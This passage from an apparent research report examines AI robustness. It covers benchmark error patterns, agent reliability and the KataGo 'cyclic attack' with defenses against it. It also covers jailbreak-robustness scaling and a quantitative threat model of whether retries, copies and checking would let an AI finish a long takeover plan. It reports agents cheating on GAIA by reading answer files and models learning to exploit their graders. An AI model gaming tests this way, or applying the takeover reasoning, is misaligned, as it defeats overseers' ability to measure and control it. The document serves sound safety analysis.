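Their mistakes are clustered. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had been spread evenly, it would have passed about 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of the families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families.

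"Easy for people" also needs qualification. At least three of four human raters had answered each original question correctly, but Faisal reports that the raters averaged only 90.8% on one try. By that measure, the best models were already more accurate than people. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Human errors aren't evenly spread, so the real figure could be much higher, but the standard would still be demanding for anyone.

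The selection of questions makes it hard to tell how much models have improved. A question qualified if the five older models made at least one error in 20 total tries. A question that each model answered correctly 97% of the time would still have had a 46% chance of qualifying. Some of the questions were probably almost solved when the researchers wrote them, so a newer model's success on those isn't evidence of progress. The researchers also excluded every question that no model got wrong, so the test overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general.

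### Seeing is harder than reading

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. These errors included misjudged positions, directions and paths (31% of all errors) and miscounted objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Perception errors made up such a large share partly because 316 of the 544 questions include an image. But if they happen only on those questions, a question with an image still produced, on average, at least about twice as many errors as one without.

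Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. One likely explanation is that a model reasons from what it has taken from the picture, so if it missed a mug, thinking longer about the mugs it found won't correct the count. Looking again doesn't reliably help either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test with scientific images, lets models run code and inspect the images with special tools. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 used tools 3.6 times as often as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% compared with Sol's 59%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions about things people see easily, also finds consistent weaknesses.

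Models have done better on text. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions, many of them trick questions, that need only everyday knowledge of space, time and people. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The test's makers used to state on its website that these people outperformed every model, the best being Claude Fable with 81.9%, but they have crossed that claim out.

Models that can prove new theorems can also miscount the mugs in an image. This contrast between text and images is evidence against the view that robustness grows evenly with capability. But it also fits a simple explanation, that vision is a few years behind and will catch up.

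### Agents that repeat a task

Some skeptics of AI takeover rely on the agent reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, which examines longer tasks. The researchers tested agents based on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves browsing the web and working with files, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench's airline section. They left out the section's other 24 tasks because an earlier team had found mistakes in them.

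Each agent did each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways:

- Reworded instructions: five paraphrases of each task that kept its meaning, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription".
- Injected faults: tools that failed 20% of the time, for instance by returning an error.
- Altered formats: the same information with its fields renamed or its dates written differently.

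Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes scores for all 15 agents. The following comparison shows the average scores of the five least accurate and the five most accurate agents. All scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1.

| | Five least accurate agents | Five most accurate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.85 | 0.89 |
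| Robustness to injected faults | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Robustness to altered formats | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Confidence matches actual success rate | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Confidence separates successes from failures | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The most accurate agents handled faults and altered formats almost perfectly. They also broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, and their stated confidence was much closer to their real success rate. An agent that copes with a broken tool or a rearranged database does not look brittle in the way older software often was.

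Agents still did worse when instructions were reworded. The robustness score is a proportion, so it doesn't show how many tasks an agent lost. By these averages, rewording would lower accuracy by about nine percentage points for the stronger agents and about five for the weaker ones. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents should tolerate real technical failures but still have trouble with paraphrased instructions.

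Consistency also improved little. An agent would score 0.81 if each task had its usual outcome 95% of the time, and 0.71 if the figure were about 92%. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one. The agents tended to take the same kinds of actions on every run but in a different order.

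The two rows about confidence measure different things. If an agent solves 80% of its tasks and always says it is 80% sure, its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't show which tasks it got wrong. When researchers picked one success and one failure at random, the strongest agents had been more confident in the success about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse at this than older ones. Someone who relied on such an agent to flag its own mistakes would miss many of them.

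Rabanser and colleagues suspect, but can't confirm, that companies deliberately trained their models to follow rules and state realistic confidence. If so, those qualities improved because the companies worked on them, and other kinds of reliability may need the same work.

#### How far the study reaches

The study covers only two sets of tasks, one of them very small, and tests each with only one way of turning the models into agents. An AI judged whether the agents broke rules, and it may have made mistakes. The study also used settings that reduce random variation in answers, so agents in ordinary use may be even less consistent. The near-perfect scores for faults and formats come from tests with fairly mild disturbances.

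An early version of the study understated how consistent agents were. Its formula gave a task a score of zero if the outcome varied at all over the five runs, whether the agent succeeded four times or two. Several readers noticed this, and the final version uses a formula that distinguishes these cases.

The researchers also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The agents had access to a file containing the correct answers, some folder names revealed which test they were taking, and many agents went straight to websites with copies of the answers. Looking up the answers is a shortcut because it raises the score on this test but doesn't help with any new task. The researchers blocked these routes and reran the tests.

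The gap between accuracy and reliability remained after these corrections. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The tracker has no results for later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

VIALS-AA offers newer evidence about consistency, though only for scientific images. Artificial Analysis ran each of its 161 tasks three times. The models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader in November 2026, solved 103 tasks all three times. Some recent models are therefore much more consistent than others with similar peak ability.

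#### Whether perfect accuracy would settle the matter

Rabanser and colleagues anticipate the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable, since a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can safely be certain of every answer. They accept this but consider it irrelevant in practice, because models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones. While models still make mistakes, two equally accurate models can differ in how predictable their failures are.

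They concede slightly too much in their reply, because perfect accuracy on one set of tasks guarantees reliability only on that set. Bhatia's model solved 99.9% of random boards, and a somewhat better one might solve all of them and still fail on a board that was one move from finished. Becoming more capable would automatically make a model robust only if the tasks that made it capable also covered the conditions in which it might fail.

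### Whether the failures are shrinking or moving

These results could mean that easy failures are becoming rarer and that further progress will mostly eliminate them. They could also mean that these failures keep moving to situations that tests don't cover, so that models' robustness is improving less than it appears to be.

The case that fewer shortcuts remain as models become more capable is strong for familiar tasks. The people who once outscored every model on SimpleBench no longer do. The best models can solve every question family in Humanity's First Exam at least once, even though the exam was built from questions that some earlier model had failed. Agents rarely fail because of a broken tool. As training data become more varied, they also include more of the exceptions on which shortcuts fail.

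One argument that failures move elsewhere rather than disappear starts with how tests are written. Someone posts a model's mistake online, and researchers write test questions like it. Developers see the same posts and can train their next model on similar examples. The new model then stops making that mistake, whether or not it has improved at anything else.

A simplified calculation shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a model fails in 1,000 kinds of situation, and testers find 50 of them and turn them into a test. One company fixes only those 50. Another finds a better training method that fixes 900 of the 1,000 without targeting the test. The first company's new model scores 100% on the test, and the second's scores about 90%. But if testers secretly draw a new random sample of 50 from the original 1,000, the first model will fail in about 48 of them and the second in about 5.

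Current evidence suggests that shortcuts diminish on ordinary inputs as models become more capable, but there is almost no evidence about unusual inputs. An attempted catastrophe would involve unusual conditions, so this evidence is a poor basis for predicting how a dangerous system would behave, or for assuming that it would fail. A model can have thousands of gaps like the one in the sliding puzzle, but if they are all as rare as that one, it might never encounter any of them during a long operation.

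Several kinds of data could help to decide between the two readings.

One way to test whether shortcuts have disappeared or only been patched would be to compare models' scores on old and new questions. Google has kept 432 of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam private, which makes it harder for companies to train on them. If models did much better on the 112 public questions than on equally difficult private ones, that would suggest patching. But the private questions test the same skills as the public ones, so a better comparison would use a new test every year, written by people who hadn't seen the previous one.

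Testers could also record how much searching it takes to find a failure. A test made only of questions that some model gets wrong always contains failures, however rare they have become. If testers needed ten attempts to find one this year and a thousand next year, using the same methods and the same amount of time, failures would be getting rarer. Google is running a contest until December 15, 2026, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models get wrong. The winning entries will show where models still fail, but the organizers would also have to count the unsuccessful entries to learn how often models fail.

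Experiments on small models could separate the effect of size from that of data. Researchers could train models of increasing size on Bhatia's million scrambled boards, leaving out all the easy boards, and test whether the larger models could solve easy boards anyway. If they could, capability alone would have closed the gap. If not, researchers could add easy boards to the training data a few at a time to find out how many a model needs, and whether larger models need fewer.

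A company could repeat the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues with a modern model, training several copies that differ only in the random numbers used in training. If all the copies failed in the same places, the cause would be the data or the method, and improving either might help every later model. If each copy failed in different places, testing one would reveal little about the next. Doing this with the largest models would be very expensive, but a company could get a first answer from smaller models trained in the same way.

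## Whether superhuman systems still fail under attack

A system that rarely fails by accident may still fail constantly against an opponent who has studied it. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, because programs have played it far better than humans for years and researchers can count how often an attack beats them.

### How KataGo chooses its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

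KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search checks these quick judgments by looking ahead:

1. Starting from the current board, the program follows promising moves for both sides until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet.
2. The network evaluates that position.
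3. The program uses the result to update its rating of every move that led there.
4. After many repetitions, it plays the move that the search favors.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training brought the network's move probabilities closer to the search results and its prediction of the winner closer to each game's actual result. The improved network then made later searches better.

KataGo plays better when it examines more positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 positions it is already much stronger than the best human players.

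### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues built their attacker from the same parts as KataGo but trained it differently. It played only against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could submit any position to that network but had no access to the network's internal workings.

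The researchers first trained the attacker against an early, weak version of KataGo, because it would have learned very little from losing every game. Once the attacker was winning often enough, they moved it on to later versions, and then let KataGo search more and more positions.

The first attack exploited how games of Go end. A game is over when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computers. Human players would normally agree that the attacker's stray stones were dead and remove them, so the attack partly relied on a technicality. After the researchers gave KataGo an extra rule against passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

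They repeated the training against the patched program and found a more serious attack, which they called the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's network badly misjudges such rings. It typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

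The cyclic attack beat KataGo in 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It still won 82% at a million positions and 72% at ten million, where one move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million could plausibly be between 58% and 84%.

Searching more positions helped KataGo, but less than one might expect. If every turn offered just three plausible moves, ten million positions would cover all continuations only about 14 moves deep. KataGo searches deeper by concentrating on the moves its network rates highly, but this helps little when the network fails to identify the danger.

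Training the strongest version of the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and it examined only 600 positions per move. An early version that could beat KataGo without any search took about 1% as much to train.

The attacker beats KataGo but is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Wang and colleagues wanted this pattern because losing to a bad player is evidence of a specific flaw. No program plays Go perfectly, so a strong enough opponent could always beat KataGo, but that would show only that the opponent was a better player.

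A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people used the method against several more leading programs. Separately, Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind trained an attacker that won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero examining 800 positions per move.

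### Why Go should have been a favorable case

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) give several reasons to expect Go programs to be unusually hard to attack. The programs are far better than humans at their task, which was not true of the image classifiers and language models that researchers usually attacked. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, while someone attacking an image classifier can change any of thousands of pixels. Go is also a contest, so the purpose of training is to resist opponents.

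Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of KataGo's flaw, though they haven't proved it. KataGo mostly met opponents that played as it did, and if none of them built threats around large rings, nothing in those games would have corrected its misjudgment. In an idealized form of self-play, a player keeps finding the best reply to all its own past strategies and provably approaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training is only a rough version of this.

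Go programs might also be more vulnerable than other superhuman systems, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. It is hard to tell, because few other systems are so far above human level and also available for anyone to attack.

### Three attempts at a defense

Tseng and colleagues then tested whether three defenses could fix the problem. They wanted a program that would not make game-losing mistakes that a human would avoid, and that an attacker trained with little compute could not reliably beat. They tested each defense by training new attackers against the defended program.

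#### Training on constructed positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training the program against the cyclic attack by starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. After this training, KataGo beat the original attacker every time.

But when the researchers trained that attacker further against the defended program, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defense, its win rate rose from zero to 92%. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way. Another attacker found a new trick, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture as it expected, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

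#### Repeated adversarial training

Next, the researchers ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo stopped improving, then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo played about 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ability to play normally.

By the end of this training, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained on. The attacker from the final round, which KataGo had not trained on, could still beat it. A separate attacker that had never played any of the intermediate versions could also beat it, but rarely won once KataGo searched a few thousand positions.

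#### A different kind of network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so it combined information from neighboring points on the board and spread it outward layer by layer. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn to use local clues to judge whether stones were safe, which would fail on a large ring of stones. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At high search settings, it played about as well as top humans, but it had the same weakness. Even the original attacker, which had not been trained against the new program, won 2.5% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move.

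#### How the new attackers did

The table shows how often new attackers won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work.

| Defended program | New attacker | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed positions, December 2023 version | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Constructed positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
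| Constructed positions, December 2023 version | Same cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Constructed positions, May 2024 version | Another cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Same separately trained attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
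| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 version had trained on more attacks than the December 2023 version but lost more often at the same setting, because the researchers had trained a better attacker. The attackers' win rates are therefore all lower bounds on how often the program can be beaten. A low rate may mean that the program is robust, or only that this attacker's training stalled.

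Apart from the gift attack, nearly all the attackers that won reliably used some variant of the ring. The variants differed in the ring's size and position and in the shape of the stones inside it. Humans found these differences minor and could defend against every variant about equally easily, but KataGo's defense against one variant often failed against another. KataGo had apparently learned to handle many particular rings without learning what they had in common, which amateurs grasp quickly.

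The results favor the attackers less than they appear to. Defending KataGo against any single attack took little computing power, and during the nine rounds the researchers used 18 times as much on finding attacks as on defending against them. Defense is difficult because there are so many attacks. If the number of variants is limited, someone who could generate them with little computing power might eventually train KataGo on enough of them to fix the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying this. Wang and colleagues also thought that much more adversarial training might mean that exploiting KataGo takes too much computing power to be practical.

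### Go programs since then

Later work has mostly changed the network's architecture. *ResTNet* (2024) alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers, and its developers report that this significantly reduced the known cyclic attacker's success rate from about 70%. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable to some cyclic positions. The other defenses had failed against new attackers, and a test against a known one can't show how this network would do against those.

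In the summer of 2026, KataGo's developers released transformer networks of their own. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, says in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often, but that claim is about ordinary games. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained suggests that switching to transformers won't by itself remove the flaw. KataGo's are stronger and benefit from years of training on cyclic positions, though, so they may do better.

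In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, also beat KataGo without any such trick, losing the first game of a match and winning the other two, as 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다*. But according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he started each game with a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. In the second game, he chose an opening that settled much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and he won by four and a half points.

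The best player in the world, playing well, needed a two-stone handicap against KataGo, while a much weaker player who knew about the rings could give an earlier version a nine-stone handicap. The comparison is rough because the versions and time limits differed, but it suggests how much knowing about a flaw can help a player.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

In other fields, training a system to be as accurate as possible can make it easier to attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that this happens in a simplified setting.

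Suppose a program has to tell cats from dogs in photographs. The animal's shape points to the right answer in 90% of photographs, and its fur texture in 99%. The two clues go wrong independently. An attacker can make the texture point to the wrong animal with a change too small for people to notice, but can't alter the shape.

| The program relies on | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack |
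|---|---|---|
| Texture | 99% | 0% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% |

When texture and shape disagree in an ordinary photograph, texture is right 11 times as often as shape (0.99 × 0.10 against 0.01 × 0.90). A program trained only for accuracy will therefore always follow texture, the clue that an attacker controls. Combining the clues doesn't avoid the problem, because any rule that gets more than 90% of ordinary photographs right has to depend on texture in some cases, and an attacker can make it fail in those.

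In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI says such results suggest that the most capable systems at any given time may be especially vulnerable, because their developers will have sacrificed robustness for accuracy. It adds that making a system resist one kind of change can make it worse at resisting another, as Tramèr and colleagues found for certain changes to images.

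But the conflict in the example exists only because the clue the attacker can't change is the less informative one. People recognize cats by their shape nearly every time. If a better program could read shape correctly in 99.9% of photographs, shape would become the more accurate clue as well as the safer one, and training for accuracy would favor it. The theorem doesn't show whether more capable systems will still face this conflict, or how much accuracy real systems would have to give up.

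A conflict between strength and robustness also cannot explain what happened to KataGo. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no such fundamental conflict, since a perfect player would be both the strongest and impossible to exploit. Judging rings of stones correctly would not have made KataGo weaker.

### Whether larger language models are harder to attack

People attack language models to get answers that developers trained the models not to give, or to make a model follow instructions from someone other than its user. In 2024 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said that he and his colleagues had "got nowhere" in ten years, despite writing over 9,000 papers on such attacks.

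In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness to attack changes as models grow. They tested two families of open models, the largest over a thousand times the size of the smallest. Most of the tasks were simple classification, such as recognizing spam, which made successful attacks easy to count.

Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On movie reviews, one attack fooled the smallest model in a family almost every time but the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model about 50 times larger than another in the same family was easier to fool. On a task about word lengths, size made no difference.

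Training on attacks worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attackers' success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness. They were also better at resisting attacks that differed somewhat from the ones in their training. When the attacks differed a lot, no model of any size resisted them reliably.

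#### The race between attackers and defenders

Howe and colleagues then asked how much more an attacker has to spend when a defender spends more. On a graph with logarithmic scales, their results for each model lie roughly on a straight line, which corresponds to

A = c × Dˢ,

where D is the computing power that the defender spends on training against attacks, A is what the attacker needs in order to succeed 2% of the time, and c and s are constants for that model. If s is 1, doubling D forces the attacker to double A. If s is below 1, the attacker can keep up while spending proportionally less. With s at 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would only double the attacker's costs.

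For every model studied, s was below 1, so the attacker had the advantage. But the whole line moved in the defender's favor as models grew, which narrowed the gap between attack and defense. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it. The largest model in this comparison had about 12 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the trend holds for models as large as those companies sell now.

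#### Thinking for longer

Newer models reason step by step before they answer, and users or developers can let them reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects two of OpenAI's early reasoning models against attack. On many tasks with a clear right answer, the attackers' success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer, although the researchers had not trained the models against those attacks. Longer reasoning also generally improves a model's ordinary work, which most defenses make worse.

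Forty human testers also tried to get forbidden answers. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest. The average was about 16 at each of the three settings in between, so the improvement wasn't steady.

Longer reasoning helped much less when the rules were vague, because attackers could look for requests that the rules did not clearly forbid. The researchers compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't fix a law full of loopholes by thinking longer. A system with real responsibilities would mostly face vague rules.

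Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that extra reasoning makes smaller open models more robust, but found that it makes them less robust if attackers can see the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, so it can't replace training against attacks.

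#### What testers have found in commercial models

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers two years of testing. The institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but doing so had become much harder in some cases. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and over 7 hours to get past those of another released six months later.

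Much of that improvement came from developers' work on safeguards, including separate programs that monitor conversations. The institute found far less progress on other kinds of misuse. It also compared models' capability, measured by a difficult science test, with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Differences in capability could account for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The effort a company had put into its defenses mattered most.

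Results from 2026 are mixed. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) found that robustness rises with size among small open models that can do the task, with diminishing returns in very deep ones. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of a model that grades other models' answers and found that the middle size was generally the hardest to fool. Models in training may learn to exploit such graders. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026) found that Anthropic's leading models resisted most attacks, but that robustness did not rise steadily from one version to the next.

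The best-defended models have therefore become harder to attack, and larger models seem to benefit more from training against attacks. But capability alone is a poor guide to robustness, because a model can improve greatly at science or programming without becoming any harder to attack.

### Whether anyone will find the rare inputs

One objection is that such attacks have little to do with real use, because the inputs an attacker chooses almost never come up by chance. KataGo is good evidence for this. Its developer published it in 2019, and professionals and amateurs used it constantly as a training partner, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its flaws before they did, about three years later.

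The objection is strongest where nobody gains from a failure. A program that sorts a museum's photographs can safely have a flaw that one photograph in ten million would trigger. But even without an attacker, a service that handled a billion requests a day would encounter a flaw that rare about a hundred times daily.

Once someone who gains from a system's failure finds an input that causes it, it no longer matters how rarely that input occurs naturally. KataGo's rings almost never occurred in ordinary play, but they appeared in every game the attacker played. Thieves and hostile governments have obvious reasons to search for such flaws. Traders do too, because if a trading program reliably overpays in some odd situation, anyone who can create that situation will profit each time they do, even without understanding why the program overpays.

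FAR.AI notes that the adversary may be a "relatively stupid optimization process" rather than a person. One example is the training through which a model learns to exploit its overseer.

But even a huge search can miss flaws. KataGo's self-play was a huge search for winning strategies, and it missed the rings. Finding them took a search designed to look for such flaws, with unlimited practice games against a fixed copy of KataGo.

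Defenders with a copy of a hostile AI system could search it for flaws in the same way, but they might find one too late. KataGo's flaw went unnoticed for years, even though anyone could download the program and play against it. Defenders without a copy might have only a few encounters with the system in which to find a flaw.

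## Whether unreliability prevents an AI from completing a long harmful task

The attackers that beat the Go program KataGo lost constantly while they were learning, but they could always play another game. An AI system carrying out a long harmful plan would have a similar advantage if it could retry after each failure. People who argue that a plan with thousands of steps will almost certainly fail somewhere are assuming that the system can't retry. Unreliability therefore protects people only to the extent that the system doesn't notice its mistakes or can't undo them.

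### Fifty steps, with and without retries

Suppose a plan has 50 steps and the system has an 80% chance of succeeding at each. If a single failure ends the plan, the chance of finishing is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.001%.

Now suppose the system can tell whether a step worked and may try it up to five times. It gets stuck on a step only if all five tries fail, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. The chance of finishing all 50 steps rises to (1 − 0.00032)⁵⁰, or about 98%. Each try still has only an 80% chance of working, but the whole plan takes only about 63 tries on average, compared with 50 if every step worked the first time.

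Some failures are final, though, because they alert somebody or destroy something. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds and f the share of failures that end the plan for good. If the system can otherwise retry as often as it likes, its chance of getting past one step is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

With p at 80% and f at 10%, each try has an 80% chance of succeeding, an 18% chance of failing in a way that allows another try, and a 2% chance of ending the plan. Because the system can keep retrying, it gets past the step in 80 cases for every 2 in which the plan ends. Its chance of getting past each step is therefore about 97.6%, and its chance of completing all 50 steps is about 29%.

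Unnoticed failures have the same effect. If the system mistakes one failure in ten for a success, and the plan can't survive the mistake, the formula is the same and the chance of finishing is again 29%. The table gives the chance of finishing when the system's success rate per try is fixed at 80%.

| Share of failures that are final or unnoticed | Chance of completing 50 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
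|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 78% |
| 1% | 88% | 8% |
| 10% | 29% | practically zero |
| 50% | 0.3% | practically zero |
| 100% | 0.001% | practically zero |

The same system might be almost sure to finish the shorter plan or almost sure to fail, depending on a number that most benchmarks don't measure.

Running several copies can also help. If ten copies attempt the 50-step plan independently, and each has a 29% chance of finishing, the chance that at least one finishes is about 97%. But copies of one model share its flaws, and if whatever stops one copy would stop them all, the chance stays at 29%.

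Running more copies can even lower the attacker's chance of success. Suppose a final mistake by any copy alerts defenders, who then stop all the others before any has finished. The plan then works only if none of the ten copies makes a final mistake, which has about a 0.0004% chance of happening.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is close to ideal for retrying, because a failed proof harms nothing and a computer can detect the failure. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes it as a central algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

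The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of reducing an n-by-n grid of numbers to a single number. The determinant can be calculated with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and the conjecture was that the permanent cannot. Anthropic proved that any method for calculating the permanent needs at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c, which eventually exceeds every power of n.

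Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a program check that each step follows from the ones before. Aaronson says this certifies them well beyond what a mathematics journal normally requires.

The checker lets the model, or the people running it, discard mistakes, though it doesn't make the model less likely to make them. A model that was wrong in most of its attempts could still end up with a correct proof.

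AI systems can complete extremely long chains of steps when a checker catches their errors. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalized form of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. If any wrong line would have spoiled the proof and nobody could have checked it, the models would have had to make fewer than one error per 25 million lines to have an even chance of getting everything right. With a checker, the models lose only the time it takes to rewrite the faulty part.

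Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top. People still have to confirm that this statement means what mathematicians meant by the conjecture, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

People can also do the checking. On the same day, three computer scientists, Khanna, Putterman and Song, posted a faster method for finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had carefully verified them. Human checking is slower than Lean, and people might make mistakes, but this example shows that a generator and a separate checker can work well together even when the checker isn't a program.

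Some steps in harmful work, such as hacking, can also be checked quickly in this way. A 20% failure rate on those steps gives defenders very little protection.

### Work without a dependable check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They don't deny that progress is fast, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

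METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found a similar contrast when it added tasks that call for judgment to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. It is hard to say how demanding the first task was without knowing how many human-designed tests the staff would have considered useful.

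Training also works best on tasks where a computer can check each attempt. A model is therefore likely to be weakest at tasks that are hard to check automatically, where it is also least able to catch its own errors.

A slow check is much less useful than a quick one, even if every mistake can be undone. Take the 50-step plan again, and suppose the system has to redo everything since the last successful check whenever it discovers a failure:

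- If it can check after each step, it performs about 63 steps in total.
- If it can check only after every ten steps, it performs about 470.
- If it can check only at the end, it performs about 3.5 million.

In many parts of a takeover, an AI system would have difficulty checking whether it had succeeded. A system that tries to win an official's trust may not learn for months whether it worked, and it may wrongly believe that nobody suspects it. It might replace some of these steps with ones that are easier to check, for instance by stealing information instead of persuading someone to hand it over. Nobody knows how much of a takeover could be changed in this way, but this probably matters more than any improvement in the average success rate.

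### How long a task AI agents can finish

For its best-known measure of current AI agents, METR rates the difficulty of each task, mostly in software, by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Both horizons refer to the person's working time, which may be much longer than the agent's.

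Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says the 50% horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it.

The 80% horizon is much shorter. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated the following for the best models of February and March 2026:

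| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Public models | About 12 hours | About 1.5 hours |
| AI companies' internal models | Probably 16 hours or more | Probably 3 to 4 hours |

The 50% and 80% horizons have been growing at about the same pace, so the ratio between them isn't shrinking. For the public models, the 50% horizon is about eight times as long as the 80% horizon, a difference of three doublings. At the pace Cotra gives, models would become able to do a task four times out of five somewhat more than a year and a half after they could first do it half the time.

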